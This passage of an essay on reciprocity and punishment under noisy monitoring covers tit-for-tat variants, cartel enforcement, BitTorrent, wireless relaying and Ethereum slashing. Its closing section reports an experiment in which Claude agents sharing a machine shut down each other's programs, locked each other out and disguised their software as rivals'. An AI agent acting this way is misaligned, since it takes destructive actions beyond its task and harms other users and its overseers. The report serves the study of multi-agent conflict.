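
Those intentions are hard to read, partly because states expect others to recognize a defensive step as defensive. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would stay out because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that only constant hostility could explain it. They reasoned, much as in the second operator's log, that if they had done nothing threatening, whatever the other side did must be aggression.

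Jervis believes, based on historical cases, that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. But Jervis acknowledges that scholars study conflicts much more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows how accurate perceptions are when things go well. Mounting retaliation also doesn't prove that the parties have misunderstood each other. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly hostile measures throughout the 1930s, but Jervis argues that their aims were incompatible from the start. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China. Alternating overdraws in a log could likewise come from a faulty gauge or from two operators who each want more water than the quota allows.

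MIT OpenCourseWare suggests questions for choosing between the models. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor, because it will see any concession as weakness. Concessions are also riskier if they make the other side stronger, so extra water that an operator uses up this summer is less dangerous to concede than water it can sell to pay for more pumps.

### When programs do the retaliating

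Replacing the operators with controllers shortens the time between rounds. Suppose two controllers play tit for tat every hour, and one overdraws by mistake at nine on a Friday evening. An engineer who opens the log at nine on Monday morning will find sixty breaches, thirty by each controller, of which only the first was an accident.

The slow decay in the Markov chain also becomes much faster when controllers decide every hour. If each controller makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, its rate of keeping to the quota falls to about 76% in two weeks and 53% in eight. Operators who met once a season would take 336 seasons to fall to 76%. An operator that values next year at 90% of this year values the next hour almost exactly as much as this one, so discounting spares it little of the fall to 2.25.

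Controllers may also act at different moments. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, compares simultaneous moves with turn-taking. When two tit-for-tat players take turns, each copies the move the other has just made, so a single mistaken overdraw leads directly to unbroken mutual overdrawing. If errors of both kinds continue at a low rate, the long-run average payoff is about 2, lower than in the simultaneous game.

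So far, each retaliation has been the same size as the overdraw that prompted it. A designer might make each one 10% larger so that the penalty outweighs the gain. If both controllers do this and respond to each other every hour, the overdraws grow to about ten times their original size within a day, unless the pumps reach capacity first.

People can interrupt such a sequence if they still have control. Jervis points out that when both sides would rather surrender than fight, they can avoid war as long as one of them is free to back down at the last minute. War becomes possible when a side has irrevocably committed itself to acting on a misperception. A controller that its owner can't override is this kind of commitment, so the engineer can't end the exchange on Monday morning even after finding the cause.

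A controller whose only input is a meter also cannot learn that the other controller's valve stuck, or report that its own did. The designers have to build a channel for such messages and decide what each controller should do when one arrives. A message that includes the raw gauge readings is more useful than an explanation alone, because the other side can compare the readings with its own.

Even unverified explanations can sometimes help. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people announce their intended move in a repeated game that sometimes carried out a different move from the one they chose. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were lower. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such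 talk works only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate. If the same holds at the reservoir, letting agents explain themselves would be most useful in wet years, when keeping to the quota is already in their interest, and might do harm in a drought.

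## How long to punish and when to forgive

A fixed-length penalty keeps one false alarm from turning into permanent conflict. The operators still have to choose a length that is just long enough that they gain nothing by cheating, because any extra time adds to the losses of operators who kept to the quota when a faulty gauge reading triggers the penalty.

### The shortest penalty that deters

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and both operators see the same signal. It reports a breach 5% of the time when both comply and 90% of the time when one overdraws, but it doesn't show which one. After a reported breach, both overdraw for T seasons, ignoring the signal, and then return to the quota.

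Overdrawing forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 to each operator. Let D be the amount by which the agreement beats this at the start of a cooperative season. Cooperating adds 2 that season, since each operator earns 3 instead of 1. If there is no alarm, the next season starts with D again. If there is one, the operators wait T seasons before they cooperate again, which shrinks D to δᵀD. This gives

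D = 2 + δ(0.95D + 0.05δᵀD),

and therefore

D = 2 / (1 − δ + 0.05δ(1 − δᵀ)).

With a two-season penalty, D is 36.6 and the whole agreement is worth 56.6.

An operator that overdraws gains 2 and raises the chance of an alarm by 85 percentage points. An alarm reduces its payoff by δ(1 − δᵀ)D, so the expected loss from overdrawing is 0.85δ(1 − δᵀ)D.

| Seasons of punishment | Value of the agreement if both comply | Expected loss from a breach |
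|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 4.1 |
| Forever (grim trigger) | 40.5 | 16.6 |

Without errors, the agreement would be worth 60. A one-season penalty would preserve most of that value, but it doesn't deter breaches, because the gain of 2 from breaching exceeds the expected loss of 1.5. A two-season penalty is enough to deter both operators, so a third season reduces each operator's payoff by another 1.4 without preventing any breaches. Grim trigger likewise wastes 16.1 without preventing any more breaches.

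Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, developed this kind of temporary punishment to explain how a cartel could enforce its agreement while demand fluctuates. Members see the market price but not one another's sales, so a low price could mean either cheating or weak demand. In the model, a price below an agreed trigger starts a period of ordinary competition, after which the members restrict output again. Nobody cheats in the model, so these price wars are all caused by weak demand, just as every alarm at the reservoir is false if the penalty deters cheating.

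Some loss is unavoidable because alarms also sound in 5% of honest seasons. To deter a breach, an alarm has to reduce an operator's payoff by an average of at least 2/0.85, or about 2.35. False alarms then take away about 0.12 per season on average and 2.35 over the life of the agreement. So as long as the penalty hurts both operators equally, the agreement can't be worth more than about 57.6. Punishing every alarm for two seasons takes away slightly more than the minimum because punishments last whole seasons. A program could come closer by punishing a random 68% or so of alarms for two seasons and ignoring the rest.

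Longer penalties can be worthwhile if the operators also choose how strong the evidence must be. Take the bell-curve meter described earlier, on which overdrawing raises the average reading by two standard deviations. If the alarm sounds at one standard deviation above the honest average, the penalty must last three seasons to deter overdrawing, and the agreement is worth 48.0. At 2.2 standard deviations, the penalty must still last three seasons, but the agreement is worth 58.5 because false alarms are much rarer. At three standard deviations, the penalty must last nine seasons, yet the agreement is worth slightly more, at 59.6.

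The blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce as saying that punishing on weaker evidence but less severely usually loses efficiency, because weaker evidence is worse at separating good behavior from bad. However, the nine-season penalty depends on the errors following a bell curve. A gauge that jams at its maximum reading would trigger the penalty every time.

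### Changing how tit for tat responds

Under tit for tat, each penalty provokes another, so nothing in the strategy ends a dispute. Generous tit for tat can end a dispute by leaving some breaches unpunished. With the reservoir's payoffs, the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe always cooperates when the other side has cooperated, but punishes only two-thirds of breaches.

An operator can safely forgive the other for overdrawing at most one-third of the time. An operator that overdraws once gains 2 and then loses 3 if the other retaliates, so the gain equals the expected loss when retaliation follows two-thirds of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later loss counts for less, and the limit on forgiveness falls to about 30%.

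Suppose 5% of moves come out wrong. An operator that forgives a third of breaches then keeps to the quota 95% of the time after the other side has done so. After a breach, it does so (1/3)(0.95) + (2/3)(0.05) = 35% of the time. If c is the long-run rate of cooperation between two such operators, then

c = 0.95c + 0.35(1 − c),

which gives c = 87.5%. Plain tit for tat manages 50%. Average earnings rise from 2.25 to 2.86 per season. If the gauges misread 5% of the time and the pumps always work, the rate is about 92%. Generosity helps with both kinds of error because it doesn't require anyone to know who was at fault.

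In experiments with people, Van Lange and colleagues found that a slightly more generous partner could also undo the damage from errors. But generosity has a weakness in a changing population. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, note that unconditional cooperators can spread among generous players, and defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

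Contrite tit for tat instead tracks whether each operator is in good standing. An operator loses good standing by overdrawing, unless it was in good standing and was penalizing one that wasn't. It regains good standing by keeping to the quota. A contrite operator overdraws only when it is in good standing and the other isn't. If a stuck valve makes it overdraw, it keeps to the quota the next season while the other draws extra, and then both keep to the quota.

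Boerlijst and colleagues simulated 100 populations that began with only defectors and had a slightly higher temptation to defect than in the reservoir. Contrite strategies took over in 79 of them. But the simulations included only errors in carrying out a move, and contrition doesn't help when a gauge misreads. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, which deals with rivals who disagree about what happened, describes how each side then thinks the other owes it an apology.

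Under win-stay, lose-shift, an operator keeps to the quota if both operators did the same thing last season and overdraws if they did different things. A single error of either kind leads to one season in which only one operator overdraws and another in which both do, after which both return to the quota.

At the reservoir's payoffs, though, win-stay, lose-shift doesn't deter cheating. An operator that overdraws every season against it alternates between earning 5 and 1, while an honest one earns 3 every season. The totals are the same, but the cheat gets its 5 first, so cheating is worth more at any discount factor below 1. At 0.95, each pair of seasons is worth 5.95 to the cheat and 5.85 to the honest operator. As in the earlier calculation, a single season of mutual overdrawing is too light a penalty. Boerlijst and colleagues also construct a variant called Prudent Pavlov (Pavlov is another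 name for win-stay, lose-shift) that withstands both kinds of error and is hard for other strategies to displace.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three approaches using tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous tit for tat did very well against players that hadn't adapted to errors, but contrite tit for tat was even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. All the errors were in carrying out a choice, which contrition can repair, so the result isn't evidence for using contrition when operators have unreliable gauges.

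Tit for tat owes much of its reputation to tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, which did not include errors. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second one 25,000 times with the surviving original programs and the same payoffs as the reservoir. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat but has routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Several lesser-known entries did well when Knight and colleagues added errors or a wider range of opponents.

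A program can also try to judge whether a breach was accidental. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, begin with a British officer's story from the First World War. After a salvo landed during an informal truce, a German soldier climbed onto the parapet and apologized for "that damned Prussian artillery". Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

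One program learns rules that predict the other player's moves. When a move breaks a rule that had always held, the program keeps playing as if the rule still held and monitors the next few rounds. If the odd behavior stops, the program treats it as an accident. If it continues, the program revises its model. In a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, the reservoir's payoffs and a 10% error rate, the best version came third. Both programs above it had teams of other programs that deliberately gave them points. Waiting loses a few points when the other player has turned hostile, but in this tournament, ending cooperation over an accident lost more.

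### The benefit of the doubt

People make similar allowances when they know errors happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Depending on the treatment, the computer reversed one move in eight, one in sixteen or none. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

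In the treatments with errors where cooperation was an equilibrium, participants cooperated 63–77% of the time after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many participants later explained this leniency by saying they had assumed the first defection was an error. Errors also made participants more forgiving once cooperation had broken down. In the treatments with the largest gains from cooperation, participants who had been punishing returned to cooperation in 19% of rounds when the error rate was zero, 47% when it was 1/16 and 32% when it was 1/8.

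At the lower error rate, this was enough to protect cooperation. Participants cooperated in 82% of rounds, about the same as the 78% without errors. When one move in eight went wrong, they cooperated in only 59%. The most common strategies at the lower rate were tit for three tats, which defects only after three defections in a row, and tit for two tats, which defects only after two. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium.

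A calculating opponent can exploit this patience. Against tit for two tats, a reservoir operator could overdraw every other season and never be penalised. It would earn an average of 4 per season, and its neighbour 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this alternating strategy beats tit for two tats in every treatment, but their estimates showed no significant use of it. A program searching for the most profitable response would probably find it, so leniency that works among people may be less safe among machines.

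The same problem appears with the public signal. Suppose the operators ignore a first alarm but overdraw forever if another follows in the next season. Restraint is then worth 58.3, more than under the two-season penalty. But an operator with a clean record expects overdrawing to reduce its future payoffs by only 1.4, which is less than it gains immediately. It can therefore profit by overdrawing and then complying for a season to clear its record.

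A small penalty for the first alarm closes this gap. After a first alarm, both operators overdraw for one season and then cooperate for a season on probation. If a second alarm sounds during probation, both overdraw for eleven seasons and then start again with a clean record. A first breach now has an expected loss of just over 2, so it is no longer worthwhile. A false alarm usually leads to one season of overdrawing, and only one in twenty leads to the long penalty. The agreement is worth 57.6, which is 1 more than with a flat two-season penalty and almost as much as any penalty that hurts both sides equally could achieve.

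Users of shared resources seem to have reached a similar solution. Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), found that in communities that had long shared irrigation systems, mountain meadows and forests, a first breach typically brought only a small penalty, and penalties rose for serious or repeated breaches. A small penalty gives a user who broke a rule by mistake or in an emergency little reason to turn against the whole arrangement. Ostrom's cases can't show how much the small penalties helped these arrangements last, because the communities also had other advantages, such as rules that suited local conditions and users who watched one another.

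### Penalties that both sides would rather skip

When an alarm sounds under the two-season penalty, both operators can work out that it was probably false, since neither had a reason to cheat. Each would gain about 3.6 by skipping the penalty and returning to the quota. But if they always skip it, each operator gains by overdrawing, as happened when the operators could renegotiate grim trigger.

*Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) uses a standard test for whether an arrangement can survive renegotiation. An arrangement passes if the parties never reach a point where all of them would gain by switching to what it prescribes at some other point. The two-season penalty fails because both operators would gain by behaving as if there had been no alarm.

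Ali and colleagues use an idea called penance, which they credit to the economist Eric van Damme, to build an arrangement that passes the test. A party that cheats does favours for its next partner and gets nothing in return, after which everyone cooperates as before. At the reservoir, the operator whose meter shows a breach could keep to the quota for a season while the other overdraws. The first would earn 0 and the other 5, a total of 5 instead of the usual 6, whereas mutual overdrawing cuts the total to 2.

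This requires separate meters, because the operators must know which of them owes the penance. Suppose each meter has the same error rates as the shared signal, two simultaneous alarms cancel out, and an alarm on the penitent operator's meter during the penance restarts it. One season of penance is then enough to deter a breach, which would bring an expected loss of about 2.5. The agreement is worth 59.1, more than under any version of mutual punishment with the same error rates. The penitent operator could earn 1 instead of 0 by refusing the penance, but it would expect to lose 2.5 by prolonging it.

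The other operator earns 5 during the penance, so it profits from a false alarm. It can get extra water by making its neighbour's meter read high, whereas nobody gains from tampering with a meter when the punishment is mutual overdrawing. Penance therefore suits operators whose meters are hard to tamper with, and mutual punishment may be safer where tampering is easier.

Penance also works in larger groups. A common threat is that everyone stops cooperating after a single breach, which punishes the innocent and gives each pair a reason to make a private deal. Ali and colleagues show that if everyone can see everything, penance supports as much cooperation as would be possible if renegotiation were impossible. If each pair sees only its own dealings, the prospect of secret deals reduces cooperation, but the share lost shrinks toward zero as the group grows. These results assume that parties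 make no errors in what they observe.

### Standing firm without enforcing a mistake

A machine that never renegotiates will also carry out its full penalty after a false alarm. The harm depends mostly on how long the penalty lasts. With the public signal, each operator loses about 3.6 from a false alarm under the two-season penalty and 20.5 under grim trigger. A program that never renegotiates is therefore much less dangerous if its penalty is short, and capping the penalty's length in the code also limits the damage from errors its designers didn't foresee.

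A third party could reduce the number of false alarms that lead to penalties, which a cap doesn't do, by reviewing each alarm before the penalty begins. Suppose the reviewer cancels 80% of false alarms and mistakenly cancels 10% of true ones. The chance of a penalty falls from 5% to 1% for honest operators and from 90% to 81% after a breach. Two seasons of mutual overdrawing are still enough to deter a breach, and the agreement's value rises from 56.6 to 59.3.

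The reviewer has to judge evidence that only an innocent operator can produce, such as raw gauge readings or the water level downstream. If it believed half of all excuses without such evidence, guilty operators would benefit as much as innocent ones. The penalty would then have to rise to three seasons to keep deterring violations, and the unavoidable loss from false alarms would stay the same.

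Boyd and Mathew study how accurate such a reviewer must be. In their model, a player sometimes defects while believing that it cooperated, so the two sides disagree about what happened. The player that saw the defection asks an arbitrator to rule on it. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the defector loses its good standing. Otherwise, the player that complained loses its good standing. The player in bad standing accepts one round of punishment, and then both cooperate again.

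Even a wrong ruling ends the dispute, as long as both sides accept it. As with a shared gauge, the loser knows why it is being penalized. Arbitration in effect turns an error of perception into an error of execution, which contrition can repair. Players also have a reason not to make false accusations, because a complainant loses its standing if the complaint fails.

The arbitrator has to be more accurate than chance, but not nearly perfect. When errors are rare and cooperation gives the partner three times what it costs, the arbitrator has to be right about 75% of the time, or players do better by overlooking an apparent breach than by complaining. When half of all attempts to cooperate go wrong, 90% accuracy is still enough to deter deliberate defection. Charging for arbitration makes little difference if the fee is a tenth of the cost of cooperating. If the fee is half the cost of cooperating,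 the arbitrator has to be right nearly 90% of the time, or players will prefer to let breaches pass.

Boyd and Mathew also consider arbitrators that favour some players over others. Disfavoured players earn less, but under a wide range of conditions they still do better by cooperating than by refusing to deal with favoured partners. An operator might therefore stay in an agreement whose reviewer treats it unfairly, so its continued participation wouldn't show that the reviews were fair. A more complicated strategy might still be able to exploit arbitration, since Boyd and Mathew tested it only against departures from its own rules, a set of well-known rival strategies and the best strategies that remember a single round.

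A real cheat can keep overdrawing during a review. At the reservoir, delaying the two-season penalty by one season only slightly reduces the cheat's expected loss from a breach, but a second breach during the review would gain the cheat another 2 unless it carried its own penalty. One solution is to let the program impose a one-season penalty immediately and require review before anything longer, such as the eleven seasons for a repeated breach. This would limit the penalty for a false alarm to one season unless someone approved more.

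## Sharing rules that software already enforces

Some systems impose penalties without a reviewer. For more than twenty years, BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, has cut off partners that don't upload in return. Engineers have designed similar rules for wireless devices that relay each other's data. Ethereum, a blockchain, destroys part of a participant's deposit if the participant signs contradictory messages. The three differ greatly in how conclusive the evidence of a breach is and in what happens to someone who made an honest mistake.

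### BitTorrent's four places

People downloading the same file through BitTorrent share upload capacity by sending each other the pieces they already have, so the publisher doesn't have to supply every copy. Each download uses another user's upload capacity, so a user who only downloads gains at the others' expense.

*Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes the rule BitTorrent uses to decide who receives uploads. Each client (the copy of the program on a user's computer) uploads to four others at a time by default. Every ten seconds it picks the ones that have sent it data fastest, on average, over about the last 20 seconds. It stops uploading to the rest, which Cohen calls choking, but keeps the connections open and still accepts data from them.

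A partner loses its place when others send data faster, and there is no fixed quota, so the rule treats a freeloader the same as an honest user with a slow connection. The measurement is reliable because each client counts only the data it receives and doesn't have to convince anyone else of the count. The client also checks every piece against a cryptographic fingerprint that comes with the file, so a partner can't get credit for sending junk data.

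The client builds in forgiveness by always sending data to one partner regardless of what that partner has been sending. It gives this trial place to a different partner every 30 seconds, which is long enough for the connection to reach full speed and for the partner to start sending in return. Cohen compares the trial to cooperating on the first move of a prisoner's dilemma. The client also keeps no long-term record. Earlier versions tracked how much each partner had sent in total and performed worse, because the value of a connection changes quickly.

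Two clients that choke each other after a network fault could still go on doing so, as two tit-for-tat players go on retaliating. A client with 50 connections that picks its trial partner at random returns to any particular one about every 25 minutes, which is longer than some downloads take. The delay hardly matters, because both clients find other partners in the meantime. BitTorrent clients mostly end mutual choking by switching partners, which two operators sharing one reservoir can't do.

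### Clients built to exploit the rule

The trial place also benefits users who never reciprocate. Locher, Moore and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, built a client called BitThief that contributes no real data. It could still download entire files, and reached high speeds even when nobody with a complete copy was uploading.

A subtler strategy is to upload only as much as is needed to get data back. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, measured the connections of about 300,000 users in 2006 and calculated how much a client had to send before a partner would reciprocate. Above roughly 14 kilobytes per second, reciprocation was almost certain. A client sending each partner 100 kilobytes per second could cut that to 15 and reduce its chance of reciprocation by only 1%, but cutting further to 10 would reduce it by about 40%. Fast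 users were therefore contributing a lot of capacity for nothing in return.

BitTyrant, a file-sharing client, searches for the lowest upload rate at which each partner will reciprocate. If a partner has reciprocated for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less. If the partner stops reciprocating, BitTyrant sends it 20% more. It ranks partners by how much they return for each unit it sends, then uploads to them in that order until its capacity runs out. In tests on 114 real groups of downloaders, it finished a median of 1.72 times as fast as the most popular ordinary client, and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the tests.

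Piatek and colleagues then gave BitTyrant to everybody in a test network of 350 machines. Downloads got faster as long as users kept contributing their spare capacity, because the program used it more efficiently. When fast users withheld capacity that brought them no benefit, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for slow users and from 108 to 190 seconds for users with fairly fast connections.

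BitTorrent's reciprocity rule discourages complete freeloading, but on this evidence it explains only a small part of why the system works. Piatek and colleagues attribute most of the performance to a minority of fast, generous users, and conclude that the system works well because most people run the software unmodified. An AI agent told to minimize its owner's costs might modify it.

### When a collision looks like a refusal

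Some wireless networks have no central base station, so devices relay one another's packets (small blocks of data). Relaying uses battery power and airtime, which a device can save by leaving the work to its neighbours. A sender can check whether a neighbour relayed a packet by listening for the retransmission. But if another signal collides with the retransmission at the sender's position, the sender can't decode it, and the neighbour wrongly appears not to have relayed the packet.

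Suppose two devices each fail to hear 10% of the packets the other relays, and each refuses the same share of packets that the other seemed to refuse in the last round. After a round of full cooperation, each refuses 10%. Each then appears to refuse 19%, so both refuse 19% in the next round, and so on. The share of packets they relay falls to 0.9ⁿ after n rounds, which is below half after seven rounds and 12% after twenty. At the reservoir, mistakes could also end retaliation, and cooperation settled at 50%. Here cooperation eventually disappears, because a collision can hide a relayed packet but can't make a refusal look like a relayed packet.

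Under a generous rule of the kind described earlier, a device estimates the normal loss rate and punishes only losses above it. An allowance of 10% restores full cooperation, but the estimate has to be accurate. With an allowance of 8%, the two devices eventually refuse 20% of packets, and with 5% they refuse half. An allowance of 15% is safe for honest devices, but a selfish one could then refuse about 5.6% of packets without penalty.

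DARWIN, a protocol that Juan José Jaramillo and R. Srikant proposed in 2007, relies on contrition instead. It tracks how much each device appears to have refused beyond what it was entitled to as punishment. A device then refuses packets in proportion to the gap between its neighbour's record and its own. If collisions make both appear to refuse 10%, the gap is zero and neither punishes the other. An estimate of the loss rate still helps a device decide how strongly to respond to a gap, but it doesn't have to be exact. However, each device has to know how it appears to the other, which a contrite player with private information doesn't know, and a dishonest device can lie about how the other appears to it.

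Devices also move around, so an offender may be out of range before anyone can punish it. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, prove that a network can enforce cooperation only if the victim of a breach can always get a report to some device that later interacts with the offender. They note that some file-sharing networks don't meet this condition, because users with different interests rarely meet.

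Where messages are worth far more than the effort of sending them, prompt punishment of this kind is enough. Otherwise, the devices that might punish an offender also need enough information to coordinate, so that one breach doesn't lead to too many separate punishments. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that this is possible if the network stays connected and each device knows how many neighbours its neighbours have.

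### Ethereum's deposits

Ethereum's participants share a ledger and must not contradict themselves when they update it. Computers called validators propose and vote on blocks of transactions, and each puts up a deposit of at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online guide eth2book, describes the offences, which are proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain and casting two conflicting votes. Either could be part of an attempt to make the network accept two incompatible histories.

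Each offence leaves two signed messages that can't both be legitimate, which is better evidence than monitoring at the reservoir ever provides. Once another validator includes the pair in a block, every computer on the network can check the signatures, and the protocol reduces the offender's deposit, a penalty called slashing. A lost message or a slow connection can't produce a second signature, so a validator that didn't sign both messages is safe unless somebody has stolen its key.

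Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which took effect in 2025, the offender immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32. The rest of the deposit stays locked for about 36 days, during which the protocol charges the offender for missing votes. eth2book puts that charge at up to 0.083 ETH with 500,000 validators, roughly ten times the initial penalty.

Halfway through the 36 days comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others were caught around the same time. Let B be the offender's deposit, S the total deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T the total deposits of all active validators. The penalty is

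min(B, 3SB/T).

Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* counts 1,069,029 active validators. If each has 32 ETH, the correlation penalties are:

| Validators slashed in the same period | Correlation penalty on each, in ETH |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 |
| 39 | 0.0035 |
| 1% of all validators | 0.96 |
| 10% of all validators | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 32 (the whole deposit) |

The formula uses the number of simultaneous offences as evidence about intent. One pair of contradictory votes threatens nobody and is probably a mistake, but an attack on the ledger would need a large share of the validators to act together. The blog post *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* also argues that a large owner's mistakes tend to recur across everything it controls, so a penalty for correlation falls on that owner even if it splits its money among many accounts. The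 weakness is that a fault in widely used software would also affect many validators at once. If it made a third of them sign contradictory votes, those validators would lose their entire stake without having attacked the ledger.

### Penalties for accidents

Almost all slashings so far seem to have been accidents. According to eth2book, every case but one appears to have come from an operator running the same validator on two machines, perhaps so that one would take over if the other failed. Both machines then sign, and sooner or later their signatures conflict. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators.

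On 10 September 2025, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. SSV Network's *Slashing Post Mortem September 2025* (2025) reports that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of them outside the system meant to run them. SSV noticed the slashing at 13:17 and contacted Ankr at 13:38. Ankr shut its machines down at 13:45, which was quick by human standards but too late to prevent the penalty. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashing to operator error and finds no fault in the software.

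If each of the 39 had 32 ETH at stake, the initial penalty came to about 0.3 ETH in total. It would have been 39 ETH under the earlier rules, which took 1/32 of each deposit. Those rules still applied when 20 validators run by the company Launchnodes lost 20.04 ETH, worth $30,900 at the time, as CryptoPotato's *Lido Finance Slashed For $30,000 On Ethereum After Staking Malfunction* reports. The protocol had no way to excuse the breach, so Launchnodes itself paid the people whose money it was managing 25.663 ETH to cover the penalties and lost earnings.

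Edgington argues for removing the initial penalty because it has only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. Others defend some punishment for running duplicate machines. According to Edgington, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wanted the rule against double proposals to discourage people from running a main and a backup machine at the same time.

The reduction in 2025 also had a different motive, because the same upgrade let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH, and a penalty of 1/32 would have taken 64 ETH for one mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* examines formulas intended to greatly reduce this risk while still punishing large validators more than small ones. The initial penalty is now 1/4,096 of the deposit, the same as the reward for reporting an offence, so an owner that reported one of its own validators through another would get the money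 back. Deterrence therefore depends on the correlation penalty, the charges for missed votes and the loss of future earnings.

### Deposits that back a threat

A deposit can make a threat credible as easily as it can a promise. Suppose the second operator at the reservoir again controls the gate, and now demands 2.9 from the first to leave it open. Each still earns 3 while the gate is open, and closing it leaves the first with 0 and the second with −1. The first can ignore the demand, because the second would lose 4 by closing the gate.

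But the second operator could put 5 into a smart contract, a blockchain program that can be set up so that not even its author can change it. The contract destroys the money unless the payment arrives or the gate closes. If the first operator refuses to pay, the second gets 3 − 5 = −2 by leaving the gate open and −1 by closing it, so it closes the gate. The first operator therefore does better to pay and keep 0.1. The second gets 5.9 and recovers its deposit. As long as the threat works, the second operator loses only the use of the money while it is deposited.

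The first operator could protect itself by posting a deposit that it would lose if it paid, provided the second operator saw the deposit before making the threat. Each side therefore wants to commit first. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which one learning agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect deployed agents to compete for this position, for instance by flooding the network so that a rival's commitment never gets through.

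Somebody also has to decide the order in which commitments take effect. On a blockchain, whoever assembles the next block does this, and can read the waiting commitments and insert its own just before or after them. Sun and colleagues describe this practice as an established source of profit. A blockchain removes the need to trust one permanent arbitrator, but whoever orders the transactions still has its own interests.

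A deposit also works as a deterrent only if it is larger than what a party could gain by breaking its commitment. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss that somebody caused by exploiting a penalty smaller than the gain.

### What a machine can check

| | BitTorrent | Wireless relaying | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Upload capacity | Battery power and airtime | A common ledger |
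| Breach | Sending less than rival partners | Refusing to relay packets | Signing contradictory messages |
| Measurement | Data received in the last 20 seconds | Listening for the neighbour's retransmission | Two signatures that anyone can check |
| Penalty | No uploads, reviewed every ten seconds | Refusing the offender's packets | Loss of deposit and removal |
| Honest mistakes | Trial places and a short memory | An allowance for losses, or contrition | A light penalty if few others are slashed |

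Ethereum's slashable offences are easy for a machine to check because they consist entirely of messages that the offender signed. Everyone sees the same evidence, and nobody has to establish what happened outside the system. A failure to act leaves no such evidence, because a silent validator may have refused to act or lost its connection. A validator that only misses votes pays a small penalty for each one and isn't slashed.

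BitTorrent works with much weaker evidence because a client doesn't have to prove anything to a third party. A client that misjudges a partner withholds uploads for a short time, and both can find other partners. This approach suits a resource that the parties supply to each other in small amounts better than it would suit a shared reservoir.

Most real agreements concern events outside the computer system. A meter can sign its readings, but the signature shows only which meter produced them, and the operator may have bypassed the meter. Terms such as "reasonable use" or "except in an emergency" also require someone to judge facts that no message can settle. A smart contract would apply these terms to whatever report it received, so it could impose the wrong penalty even if the commitment to enforce the agreement was credible.

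The operators could make part of their agreement checkable by having each meter sign one reading an hour and send it to both sides. If a meter signed two different readings for the same hour, its owner would automatically lose the deposit. This would stop an operator from showing its neighbour one figure and the executor another, but it wouldn't catch the same false figure given to both, or a hidden well.

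Ethereum's way of telling accidents from attacks wouldn't carry over either. With two operators, the number of simultaneous breaches is little evidence of intent. If there were a hundred, sixty alarms on the same morning might well mean a bad batch of gauges, and a penalty that grew with the number of alarms would be harshest when the operators were most likely to be innocent.

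## Escalation and false accusation in experiments with AI agents

Ethereum's designers listed what would count as a breach before anyone joined. Agents that meet on a shared machine may have no such list, so each has to judge whether another's interference is an accident, an attack or somebody else's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how several Claude models behaved in that situation.

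### Three agents and one machine

In each run, three copies of the same model worked from separate computers on a Python program stored on a fourth. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language. Nobody told the copies about one another at the start. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The three tasks couldn't all succeed, and every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own software as a rival's. Their methods became more aggressive over time.

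The reservoir dispute began when a gauge gave a wrong reading. The agents in this experiment correctly saw that others were getting in their way and were wrong only about why, so more accurate monitoring would not have helped them. The conflict resembles Jervis's spiral model, except that the agents' goals were incompatible, so even an agent that understood the others correctly had to give something up.

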